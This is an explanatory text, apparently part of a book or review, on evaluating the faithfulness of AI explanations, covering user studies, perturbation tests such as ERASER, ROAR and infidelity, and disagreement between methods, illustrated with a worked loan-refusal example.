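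The new study corrected several simplifications in the earlier one. The earlier study had selected transactions so that half were fraudulent, while the new one kept the actual rate of 15 per cent. Analysts could now pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work, instead of only approving or declining it. The new study also measured results in money, because the earlier accuracy measure treated all mistakes equally, even though approving a fraudulent purchase costs the retailer more than blocking a genuine one of the same price.

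Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured how much revenue the analysts' mistakes lost. With the values they chose, the formula is:

lost revenue = (0.8 × value of genuine purchases blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all genuine purchases)

The 0.8 combines a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale with a 10 per cent chance of losing the customer, whose future purchases are valued at three times the current one. Blocking a genuine $100 purchase therefore costs $80, while approving a $100 fraud costs $300. The 4 in the denominator is the current purchase, counted as 1, plus the future ones, counted as 3.

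Analysts reviewed 500 transactions under each of seven conditions. In the first, they saw only the transaction data. The second added the model's risk score. Three more also showed the six most important features according to LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) or TreeInterpreter, a similar method. The last two were placebos, one listing random features and the other irrelevant details such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp.

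| What analysts saw | Lost revenue | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| … with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| … with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| … with LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| … with random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
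| … with irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The risk score made analysts faster and more accurate, but it hardly reduced lost revenue, because they caught no more fraud. None of the real explanations improved decisions over the score alone. TreeSHAP slowed analysts by about 16 seconds per transaction and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Analysts caught less fraud with every kind of explanation, but for the three real methods these differences were not significant.

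With real explanations, analysts said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often than with the score alone. The placebos, which were lists of timestamps and random features, did not have this effect, and analysts rated the information they received with them as much worse. The analysts had evidently noticed that something was wrong with the placebos, but they decided about as well with them as with the real explanations.

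This was a fairly easy test of whether people can spot a bad explanation, because seconds on a timestamp have no obvious connection with fraud. An unfaithful list that named the billing address and the customer's purchase history would have been much harder to catch. The study also had only three analysts, who saw TreeSHAP first and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by then. In interviews, the analysts asked for context on how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and for a screen that used the explanations to point them to the relevant data.

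### When a language model writes the explanation

Language models can write explanations that are far more fluent than a list of six features. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or with a step-by-step explanation.

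Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were right most often, by 12.2 percentage points over the control group, 7.2 over those who saw only the diagnosis and 9.7 over those who saw the list. Part of this advantage may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out steps and 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. Among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three forms, the step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage, but this restriction also removed the cases in which the advice could make the most difference.

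The list of possible diagnoses caused the most over-reliance, meaning that radiologists followed wrong advice. When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that diagnosis as their own answer in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for those who saw step-by-step explanations and 25 to 31 per cent for those who saw only the diagnosis. Doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, so the format may have made the advice seem more careful than it was.

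Whether the explanation was medically correct had little effect on whether radiologists followed the advice. With the list, they followed wrong diagnoses 80 per cent of the time when the explanation was also wrong and 63 per cent of the time when it was right. So radiologists did not reliably catch errors even in medical content, which their training equips them to check.

Spitzer and colleagues describe the step-by-step text as the reasoning behind the diagnosis, but they did not test whether GPT-4 actually reached the diagnosis that way. A doctor can use the text as an argument about the patient, comparing each step with the scan. The experiment supports this use, for which the steps must be medically correct but need not be faithful. She cannot learn from a sound argument for the same diagnosis whether the model routinely ignores part of the scan, and the experiment does not address that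 use.

### Why ratings cannot measure faithfulness

Developers often evaluate explanations by asking people how satisfied they are, how much they trust the model or how easy the explanation was to understand. These ratings don't measure faithfulness, which depends on whether the explanation matches how the model made its decision. Suppose two lenders send an applicant the same notice, saying she was refused because of her card debt. The first lender did refuse her for that reason, but the second refused her because of her postcode. Applicants would rate both notices the same, even though only the first is faithful.

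Ratings can reflect faithfulness only if readers have other evidence about the model, such as knowing which data it receives or seeing enough of its explanations to find contradictions. The Eurovision experiment gave people both kinds of evidence, and almost nobody used them.

Ratings do not even reliably show which explanations help people decide. Buçinca and colleagues asked 102 people whether meals in photographs had more than a given percentage of fat. Most of them got advice from a simulated AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Explanations helped somewhat, as participants were right 46 per cent of the time without advice, 68 per cent with advice alone and 74 per cent with advice and explanations.

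Each participant who received explanations saw two types, one showing four similar meals and the other listing the ingredients the system had recognised. When the system was wrong, participants answered correctly 63 per cent of the time with similar meals and 48 per cent with ingredient lists. Yet 65 per cent trusted the version with ingredient lists more, 68 per cent found it more helpful and 63 per cent preferred it, so a developer who chose by popularity would have picked the version with which people did worse when the system was wrong.

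Preferences also changed with the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answers instead of judging the meals. Most preferred the similar meals, and both types of explanation led to equally accurate predictions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people have to think about an explanation to predict the system's answer, but can skim it when they only need to decide about the meal. If so, studies that ask people to predict a model's output may overestimate how carefully a busy doctor or lender reads its explanations.

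### The case against plausibility as a criterion

Many researchers nevertheless use plausibility to judge their methods. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), where XAI stands for explainable AI, cites a review of 312 papers that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, more than measured any other criterion. They usually did so by comparing the explanation with one that people had provided:

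plausibility = similarity between the features people marked and the features the explanation marked

For an X-ray, the score could be the area that both a doctor and the heat map highlight, divided by the area that either highlights. This calculation doesn't use the model's computation, so a method could get a perfect score by learning to copy doctors' markings without examining the model.

The paper's central objection is that people and models decide differently, so a person's explanation is the wrong standard for judging a model's. Developers can reasonably train a classifier to match doctors' diagnoses, because the diagnosis is what they want from it. But an explanation should describe what the classifier did, even if no doctor would do the same. Training the classifier to use the same features as doctors may improve it, but does not make the method used to explain it more accurate.

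Pursuing plausibility also produces more of what the paper calls misleading explanations, which are convincing explanations of wrong predictions. Suppose a model is right about 90 patients out of 100, and its explanations look odd for 8 of the 10 it gets wrong. A doctor who rechecks predictions with odd explanations could catch those 8 errors. If the developers adjust the explanation method until all 100 explanations look sensible, she loses that warning. She may trust each prediction more when she reads it but will trust the whole system less once she discovers the errors.

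The paper accepts that plausible explanations help people understand a decision and trust it. It would keep plausibility as an intermediate measure, so that explanations convince people when the model is right and not when it is wrong. That would help decision-makers, but Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary display of random words and punctuation marks meets this goal perfectly without being faithful. The proposal works only if developers test faithfulness separately, and the paper does assume that explanations are already reasonably truthful.

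A defender of plausibility can reasonably object that an explanation doesn't protect people who can't understand it. About half of the participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues could not use a true counterfactual or a true description of the model, and the clinicians who saw the biased model's heat maps gained almost nothing from them. An applicant who receives an accurate formula she cannot read is no better able to contest a refusal than one who receives no explanation.

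But this argument supports explanations that people can understand, not necessarily ones they find convincing. The refused applicant would find the card-debt notice more convincing than the postcode notice, but no easier to understand. Her disbelief at the postcode notice may also prompt her to complain.

The lender can test whether people understand a notice by asking them, for example, whether income counted for or against the applicant. This works better than asking whether the notice was clear, because people can be confident when they are wrong. But testing readers can't show whether card debt decided the case. To find that out, someone has to remove the debt and run the model again.

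## How is faithfulness tested for models that score or classify?

Researchers usually cannot compare an explanation with the true one, because nobody knows the true explanation of a complex model's decision. A developer can read every number inside a neural network that classifies photographs and still not know which parts of a photograph mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that researchers would not need to estimate what was important to a model if they already knew it.

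They therefore check what would follow if an explanation were true. If a lender refused someone because of her postcode, changing the postcode should change the model's output, and anyone with access to the model can see whether it does. The loan model is well suited to trying out these perturbation tests because its whole calculation is visible. The applicant starts with 600 points, gains 40 for income, and loses 15 for card debt and 50 for her postcode. Her final score is 575, which is 25 points short of approval.

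### Removing and keeping the named inputs

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) used two perturbation tests in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text. Each explanation lists some words from the text. In the first test, the tester deletes those words and records how much the model's probability for its original answer falls. In the second, the tester gives the model only those words.

comprehensiveness = probability with the full text − probability without the named words

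sufficiency = probability with the full text − probability with only the named words

Suppose a model gives a 90 per cent probability that a film review is positive, and the explanation consists of the words "an absolute delight". If removing these words lowers the probability to 40 per cent, comprehensiveness is 0.5, so the answer depended heavily on them. If the words alone give 85 per cent, sufficiency is 0.05, so they were almost enough to produce the answer. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score. Despite the name, an explanation can score well on comprehensiveness and still leave out other words that mattered.

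For the loan, the simplest version of these tests sets inputs to zero points and checks whether the decision changes. As before, removing the applicant's card debt leaves her refused at 590 points, while removing the postcode penalty gets her the loan at 625, so only the postcode passes the removal test. Both inputs pass the sufficiency test, because she is still refused if card debt is the only input that counts (585 points) or if the postcode is (550 points).

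Card debt passes the test too easily as an explanation. Every applicant starts exactly at the pass mark, so even a one-point deduction would be sufficient for a refusal. A lender could defend a notice that cites card debt by truthfully saying that it passed a recognised test of faithfulness.

The formulas give more information than a pass or fail. If we measure the model's support for refusing her by how many points she is short of 600, the support is 25. Removing the postcode lowers it to −25, so the postcode's comprehensiveness is 50, compared with 15 for card debt. Its sufficiency score is −25, compared with 10 for card debt. Lower sufficiency scores are better, so the postcode does better on both measures.

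The removal test can miss an important input if another input can take its place. Shanklin and colleagues describe penalties that apply when either of two factors is unfavourable. Suppose the loan model applied a single 50-point penalty if the postcode, the phone prefix or both were flagged, and the applicant had both flags. Removing either flag would leave her score at 575, so neither would seem to matter. The sufficiency test would identify both, because either flag alone produces a refusal.

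Sufficiency tests have the opposite weakness, because they can miss inputs that matter only in combination. In the credit model by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy credit use raise the output only when both are present. Keeping either one alone therefore has no effect, but removing either one cancels the whole increase. A tester can avoid both problems by removing and keeping inputs in groups, but 20 inputs form more than a million groups.

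DeYoung and colleagues applied the tests to four ways of scoring words: LIME, random numbers, gradients (how strongly the output reacts to a slight change in each word's numerical representation) and attention weights (how much of each word the network passes on to its next step). They removed or kept the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averaged the results. The table shows each method's scores for film reviews and its agreement with the evidence people had marked.

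| Method | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed most closely with people, but LIME did best on both tests of faithfulness, as it did on six of the seven datasets. This result calls for some caution because LIME, much like these tests, works by removing words.

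### What replaces a removed input

Most models need a value for every input, so a tester who removes a value has to replace it with another, called the baseline. For the loan model, the baseline could be zero points or either set of averages used earlier to illustrate Regulation B. Applicants who only just qualified averaged +30 for income, −10 for card debt and −20 for postcode, while all applicants averaged +80, 0 and −20.

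| Test | Zero points | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt removed | 590, refused | 580, refused | 590, refused |
| Postcode removed | 625, approved | 605, approved | 605, approved |
| Income removed | 535, refused | 565, refused | 615, approved |
| Only card debt kept | 585, refused | 595, refused | 645, approved |
| Only postcode kept | 550, refused | 570, refused | 630, approved |
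| Only income kept | 640, approved | 610, approved | 620, approved |

If the baseline changes to the average of all applicants, while the model and the applicant stay the same, income passes the removal test because she would have got the loan with an average income. The postcode now fails the sufficiency test because an otherwise average applicant would still get the loan after losing 50 points.

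Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a refusal notice can help settle which baseline to use. The notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving her, and should help her see where she fell short, so they favour a baseline close to the approval threshold. They examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing reasons. It allows such a baseline, but the researchers illustrate it with a strong applicant as the baseline, at the 75th percentile on every input. Comparing the 575-point applicant with people who just qualified gives the same passes and failures as using zero points.

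An average can also be a value that no real applicant has. A postcode flag lowers an applicant's score by either 50 points or nothing, so no one loses the average of 20. This doesn't matter in a model that only adds up points, but a more complex model may behave unpredictably when given a value that never occurred in its training data.

Images are harder still, because no colour or pattern reliably represents missing content. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave a classifier images containing only a baseline, such as a single colour or noise. For most baselines, the classifier still confidently classified the image as an object.

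### Deletion curves

Feature attributions often rank every input, and a deletion curve tests the whole ranking. The tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels of an image with the baseline, then the next highest, and so on, and records the model's score for its original answer after each step. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly.

deletion score = average of the model's score over all steps (lower is better)

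The insertion test works in reverse, restoring the most important pixels first to an image that contains only the baseline.

For the loan, a good ranking of the reasons for refusal should make the applicant's score rise quickly as the tester removes each reason in order. Removing the postcode, then card debt, then income takes the score from 575 points to 625, 640 and 600, an average of 610 across the four scores. Removing card debt first, then the postcode and income, takes it from 575 to 590, 640 and 600, an average of about 601. The ranking that puts the postcode first gets the higher average, as it should.

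Testing an explanation by removing the inputs it ranks highest is less reliable on photographs. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) tested six attribution methods this way and also removed pixels at random. In the early steps, random removal lowered the model's score faster than removing the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image. Taken literally, this would mean that a random ranking of pixels explained the model better than Grad-CAM did.

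Wang and Wang suspected that scattered missing pixels disrupted the model more than a single missing region of the same size. They used Grad-CAM to choose a region, then removed random pixels inside it. This lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM-guided removal or fully random removal, so both the information lost and the scattering seem to matter. The test can therefore favour methods that highlight isolated pixels, even if those pixels were not the most important.

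Picard and colleagues found that the baseline can also change which method scores best. When they tested over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 photographs, the ranking changed considerably with the baseline. They also proved that this can happen even with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

For example, suppose input A has a value of 1 and a weight of 3, while input B has a value of 10 and a weight of 1. Setting A to zero changes the output by 3, and setting B to zero changes it by 10, so B looks more important. If the tester instead adds random noise averaging 0.5, A changes the output by 1.5 on average and B by 0.5, so A looks more important. Replacing inputs with zero therefore favours methods that multiply weights by values, while adding noise favours methods that report the weights alone. A developer could choose whichever test favours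 her own method.

The insertion test gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues do not take this as a sign of reliability, because about 80 per cent of a method's insertion score came from steps at which the images were still very unlike real photographs. Among the baselines they tested, those that removed more information also made the images less realistic. Their own baseline, which they generate separately for each model, improves this trade-off but does not eliminate it.

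### Retraining without the named inputs

When a model does badly on an altered image, the cause may be the lost information or just the strangeness of the image. Hooker and colleagues tried to separate these with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They replace the most important pixels in every training and test image with an average colour, train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy:

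loss of accuracy = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the retrained model

The new model has learned to ignore the replacement pixels, so they should no longer distort its predictions. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the original pixels were probably informative.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original model was right 76.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced a random 90 per cent of each image, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A model retrained on such images reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the original drop came from the images being unlike those the model was trained on, not from lost information.

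Three common explanation methods, including Guided Backprop, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two others, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better. Both add noise to an image many times and combine the resulting attributions.

Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which were informative. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless inputs, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 were gone.

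But ROAR tests a different model from the one that made the decision. If the retrained loan model used phone prefixes instead of postcodes, postcodes would look unimportant, even though the original model took 50 points off the applicant's score because of her postcode. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the interchangeable inputs are gone, so they repeat the test, removing different amounts of the input. This can show that the data contain interchangeable inputs, but not which of them the original model used.

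ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues had to create 540 altered datasets and train five models on each. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; also at a workshop in 2026) reports that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry attributions, which spread importance smoothly across an area.

### Predicted and actual changes

Some explanations give numbers that a tester can check directly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure called infidelity. The tester changes some inputs, uses the explanation to predict how much the output should change, and compares this with what happens:

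infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

In symbols, for a model f, a case x, attributions φ and a random change I to the inputs:

infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

E is the average over all the changes the tester might make to the input, and I·φ is the change in the model's output that the attributions predict. A perfect explanation scores zero.

For the loan, the true attributions of +40 for income, −15 for card debt and −50 for the postcode exactly predict the effect of removing each input, so their infidelity is zero. Suppose a false explanation gives the correct attribution for income but attributes all 65 lost points to card debt and none to the postcode. It predicts that removing card debt will add 65 points, when it adds only 15, and that removing the postcode will add none, when it adds 50. Each of these predictions is off by 50 points, and the prediction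 for income has no error. Squaring the errors and averaging over the three removals gives an infidelity of about 1,667.

The test would miss these errors if the tester only removed all three inputs together. Both explanations would correctly predict a change from 575 to 600 points, so the false one would get a perfect score. More generally, Yeh and colleagues prove that if the tester only replaces the whole case with a baseline, any explanation whose numbers add up to the right total is optimal under that test. SHAP's numbers add up by design, so an exact total is not evidence that the individual shares are right.

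The changes a tester chooses also largely determine which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues show that making tiny changes to one input at a time favours gradients, while changing groups of inputs in a particular mix favours the values SHAP calculates. They see this flexibility as useful because a tester can choose changes that suit the data. With photographs, for example, they remove whole squares instead of scattered pixels, because a single missing pixel can largely be guessed from its neighbours.

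They also measure sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the case changes slightly. This measure cannot replace a test of faithfulness, because an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score. A lender that sent the card-debt notice to everyone it refused would get that score.

### Randomizing the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the model's learned weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) used this idea to test heat maps. The tester makes a heat map of the same image before and after randomizing the weights, then compares the two. She can randomize the whole model at once, one layer after another, or a single layer. A related check compares the original map with one from a model trained on shuffled labels, which cannot have learned a real connection between images and labels.

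*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps produced by Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the model's weights or its training data, although both methods had performed well on other tests. A developer could hardly use such maps to find a fault in what the model had learned.

However, whether a method passes the check depends on the images and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained a digit and another shape, and trained one model to recognise the digit and a second to recognise the shape. Guided Backprop passed this modified check because it highlighted the right object for each model and gave visibly different maps for a random model.

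Passing this randomization check is also weak evidence of faithfulness. By randomizing the points in its loan model, the lender would catch a system that wrote "card debt" on every notice, but not one that always named the applicant's smallest deduction instead of the largest. The second system would pass because its reasons would change whenever the points changed, yet it would still send the 575-point applicant the card-debt notice.

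### Models with a known answer

Researchers can build a model whose reasons they already know and check explanations against those reasons. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that ordinary metrics usually show only how explanation methods compare with each other, because the correct attributions are unknown. It proposes a benchmark of unit tests, which in programming are small checks with a known correct result.

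Wang and Wang used this approach to examine a metric called Pointing Game, which checks whether the most important pixel lies on the object in the picture. They trained a linear model to recognise handwritten digits, so the true contribution of each pixel was its value times its weight. They then changed the model so that a pixel in the top left corner contributed most to every digit's score. This raised all the scores equally, so the model's answers and its accuracy of 79.51 per cent did not change. The Pointing Game score fell from 100 per cent to 0 because the most important pixel was no longer on the digit, although the explanations were exactly right both times.

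When researchers design only the data and let a model learn from it, they can be less sure of the correct explanation, because the model may ignore the signal they planted. Adebayo and colleagues therefore measured how often a hospital's tag changed the model's output before testing whether heat maps revealed the tag's influence. Models whose reasoning is fully known also tend to be simple, so a method that explains them correctly may still fail on a large neural network.

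Even someone who knows exactly how a model works cannot always identify a single correct attribution. For example, income's share of a loan score depends on the starting point used for comparison. A benchmark designer has to choose one starting point, and may mark down a method that correctly uses another.

Pinto and Paquette propose involving people in the test. They designed a questionnaire about a neural network that detects students who exploit a learning program instead of learning from it. Participants see the patterns of actions that the network looks for, then predict its output for a new sequence or pick the change that would reverse a given output. They can do this reliably only if they understand the explanation and it matches the model's behaviour. But wrong answers could mean either that the explanation was unfaithful or that people misunderstood it. Right answers don't prove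 faithfulness either, because, as Rudin argued, an imitation can match a model's outputs while using different features.

### When tests disagree

These tests often conflict on which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, cites a finding by Tomsett and others that several popular metrics correlate only weakly. The method that one metric ranks highest is often the one another ranks lowest. The survey recommends using several metrics and reporting where they conflict.

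Wang and Wang conclude that researchers should not call an explanation of a deep neural network faithful until someone solves these problems. Shanklin and colleagues are less pessimistic. They compared eight tests and found that each involves three choices: which altered cases to compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the tests disagree largely because they check different claims, and that a test can produce a definite result once researchers specify the claim.

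This view works well in the loan case. An applicant who reads that the lender refused her because of card debt will probably assume that she would have got the loan without that debt. The removal test checks that claim, and the notice fails. The notice passes the sufficiency test, but this supports only the much weaker claim that card debt would have been enough for a refusal if nothing else had counted. The lender should not rely on that result unless the notice explicitly makes the weaker claim.

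Even when the claim is specific, someone testing whether an image classifier depended on a dog's ears has to replace the ears with something, and the replacement itself may affect the model's output. The result is more convincing if several realistic replacements have the same effect.

### A good average and a wrong notice

Benchmarks normally summarise a method's performance over many cases. For example, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a faithfulness score as the share of test cases in which changing the top-ranked input moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one. A method that scored 95 per cent would fail this test in one case out of twenty.

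Even an explanation that passes may be misleading. Suppose the loan model also received the applicant's preferred language for letters, which earned no points. An explanation that ranked card debt first and language last would pass, because removing card debt changes her score by 15 points and changing the language has no effect. The test would not show that the postcode mattered more than either.

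Averages of comprehensiveness can hide failures more thoroughly, because they do not even show how many cases failed. Suppose 100 refused applicants all have the same points as the 575-point applicant. An explanation method correctly names the postcode on 90 notices, where removing it adds 50 points, and names card debt on the other 10, where removing it adds 15:

average comprehensiveness = (90 × 50 + 10 × 15) / 100 = 46.5

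The best possible average is 50, so the method reaches 93 per cent of the maximum. Yet ten people would still have been refused the loan if the lender had ignored the factor named in their notice.

A developer can often tolerate this error rate, because 90 correct explanations out of 100 would clearly point her to the postcode flag, which she can then test. She should still check how the errors are distributed. Ten errors scattered at random would hardly affect her conclusions, but ten that all concerned self-employed applicants could hide a fault in how the model treats that group.

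The 90 correct notices do not help an applicant whose own notice wrongly gives card debt as the reason. Pinto and Paquette argue that researchers should evaluate an explanation according to who will use it, and that perfect faithfulness may not be necessary in every context. For a notice telling one person why she was refused, the relevant standard is whether the stated reason is true of her case.

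Only some of the tests can show whether a particular applicant's notice is right. A lender can apply removal, sufficiency and infidelity tests to a single applicant because they use her own data and the model that scored her. ROAR compares the accuracy of models on whole datasets, randomization checks show whether a method responds to what a model has learned, and tests with known answers show how a method performs on other, specially built models. A developer can use these last three to choose an explanation method, but they don't show that an individual notice is right.

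The lender could therefore choose a method by its average and still check every notice before sending it. For the 575-point applicant, the lender runs the model one extra time with the card debt removed and gets 590, which shows that the notice is wrong.

For some applicants, a lender needs to test inputs together, because removing any one of them wouldn't change the decision. Suppose an applicant gains 40 points for income but loses 60 for missed payments and 60 for her postcode, leaving her with 520. Removing either deduction gives 580, which is still a refusal, but removing both gives 640 and an approval. Her notice should name both deductions and make clear that correcting only one would not have been enough.

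## Which explanation counts when methods disagree about the same decision?

A lender has to decide which reason to put in a notice before it can test the notice, but explanation methods often give different main reasons for the same decision. Sometimes one method describes the model inaccurately. Accurate methods can also disagree, because they measure different things.

### One refusal, two main reasons

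Accurate methods can easily disagree when inputs act together. Suppose the lender changes its model so that it multiplies an applicant's card debt, in thousands of dollars, by her number of late payments, and deducts the result:

score = 600 + income points − card debt × late payments

A new applicant gains 10 points for income, owes $5,000 and has paid late four times. She loses 20 points and finishes at 590, which is 10 short of approval.

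Neither input caused the deduction alone, since she would have lost nothing if either had been zero. SHAP divides the deduction by comparing her with a baseline and averaging over both orders in which it can reveal the inputs:

share of debt = (her debt − baseline debt) × (her late payments + baseline late payments) / 2

The formula for late payments is the same with the two inputs swapped. Suppose a typical applicant who barely qualified owes $4,000 and has one late payment, while the typical applicant overall owes $1,000 and has three. The table also shows the gradient, which here is the number of points she would lose for one more unit of each input.

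| Method | Card debt | Late payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with applicants who only just qualified | 2.5 | 13.5 | Late payments |
| SHAP, compared with all applicants | 14 | 3 | Card debt |
| Gradient | 4 per extra $1,000 | 5 per extra late payment | Late payments |

With all applicants as the baseline, SHAP and the gradient give different main reasons. SHAP's main reason also changes with the baseline, and the gradient's changes with the units. If the lender recorded debt in units of $10,000, one more unit would lower the score by 40 points, and the gradient would rank debt first. None of these results is a mistake. Since Regulation B's official interpretation allows both comparisons, the lender could probably defend either reason.

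### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Almost always, 22 of them used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said that two methods disagreed if they gave different top features, ranked them differently or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the result. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the refusal in another.

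The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods that use gradients. Their simplest measure was:

feature agreement = features that appear in both lists of the top k / k

Stricter measures counted a shared feature only if it also had the same rank, the same direction or both.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit records, which have 20 features instead of 7. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simpler model that combines weighted inputs. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

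For photographs, agreement between methods varied with the level of detail. LIME and SHAP ranked the importance of regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Feature agreement can make methods look more consistent than they are. On the COMPAS data, the comparison covered the top five of only seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three. Two random lists would share 71 per cent of their features on average. Some pairs of gradient methods also agreed consistently, but they work in similar ways, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

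Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP 67 per cent of the time and one of the gradient methods only 7 per cent. They commonly cited a method's theory or publication date, its fit with their intuition, or the fact that people usually use LIME and SHAP for this kind of data, none of which involves checking the model.

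Fourteen participants had seen explanation methods disagree in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's figure of 86 per cent for practitioners who used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do therefore represents only 12 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that developers can control how much explanation methods disagree about them. This could make explanations more consistent, but not necessarily more faithful, since two methods can give the same wrong reason.

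### What an explanation can reveal about a model

Even if everyone agreed on one method, its explanations might reveal little about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a person learns from an explanation. Before seeing it, she knows her result and perhaps something general about the model, such as that it is a decision tree with at most three levels. Many models fit that knowledge, and the explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation.

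Ruling out a few models is not enough. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if the models that remain are less flexible as a group. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a group of models can match random labels. To calculate it, one draws n random cases, labels each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the model in the group whose outputs match the labels best. The complexity is the average best match over many repetitions. In symbols, for a group of models F, cases x and labels σ:

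R(F) = E[maximum over f in F of (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) / n]

An explanation is informative if:

R(models that fit her result and the explanation) < R(models that fit her result)

If the remaining models can match coin tosses as well as before, the explanation has not usefully narrowed down how the model might treat other people. An explanation can therefore be faithful but uninformative. "We refused you because you scored 590" is true of the loan model, but it adds nothing for an applicant who already knows her score.

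Suppose an applicant knows that a model only adds up weighted inputs. The gradient gives her the weights, and these and her score determine the whole model. But if she knows only that the model's output changes smoothly, the gradient is uninformative. To prove this, Günther and colleagues take a model that matches the coin tosses and alter it only in an area around the applicant, so that it has the required gradient there. They make the area small enough to exclude all the other cases, so the altered model matches those cases as well as before.

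This problem also affects SHAP, although that is less obvious because SHAP uses the model's output across much of the data. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put each random case in its own tiny region and still produce the required SHAP values for the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | A function whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
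| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchors rule with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchors rule without exceptions | – | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | A tree of any depth or any smooth function | A tree of limited depth |
| Closest possible counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth or any smooth function |

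The closest counterfactual and the rule without exceptions work even for very complex models because they describe a whole region. If the applicant receives the closest counterfactual, she knows that everyone more similar to her than that case gets the same result as she did. But software usually searches for a nearby case with a different result and cannot guarantee that it is the closest. A developer could also make gradients informative by guaranteeing that they change only slowly around the applicant's case, provided the model's slope is limited.

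The theorem shows that explanations of complex models can be uninformative, not that they are false. It covers, for example, models that add up a separate function of each input. For these models, SHAP recovers exactly how much each input contributed compared with the average, but its explanation is uninformative if the functions can be arbitrarily complicated.

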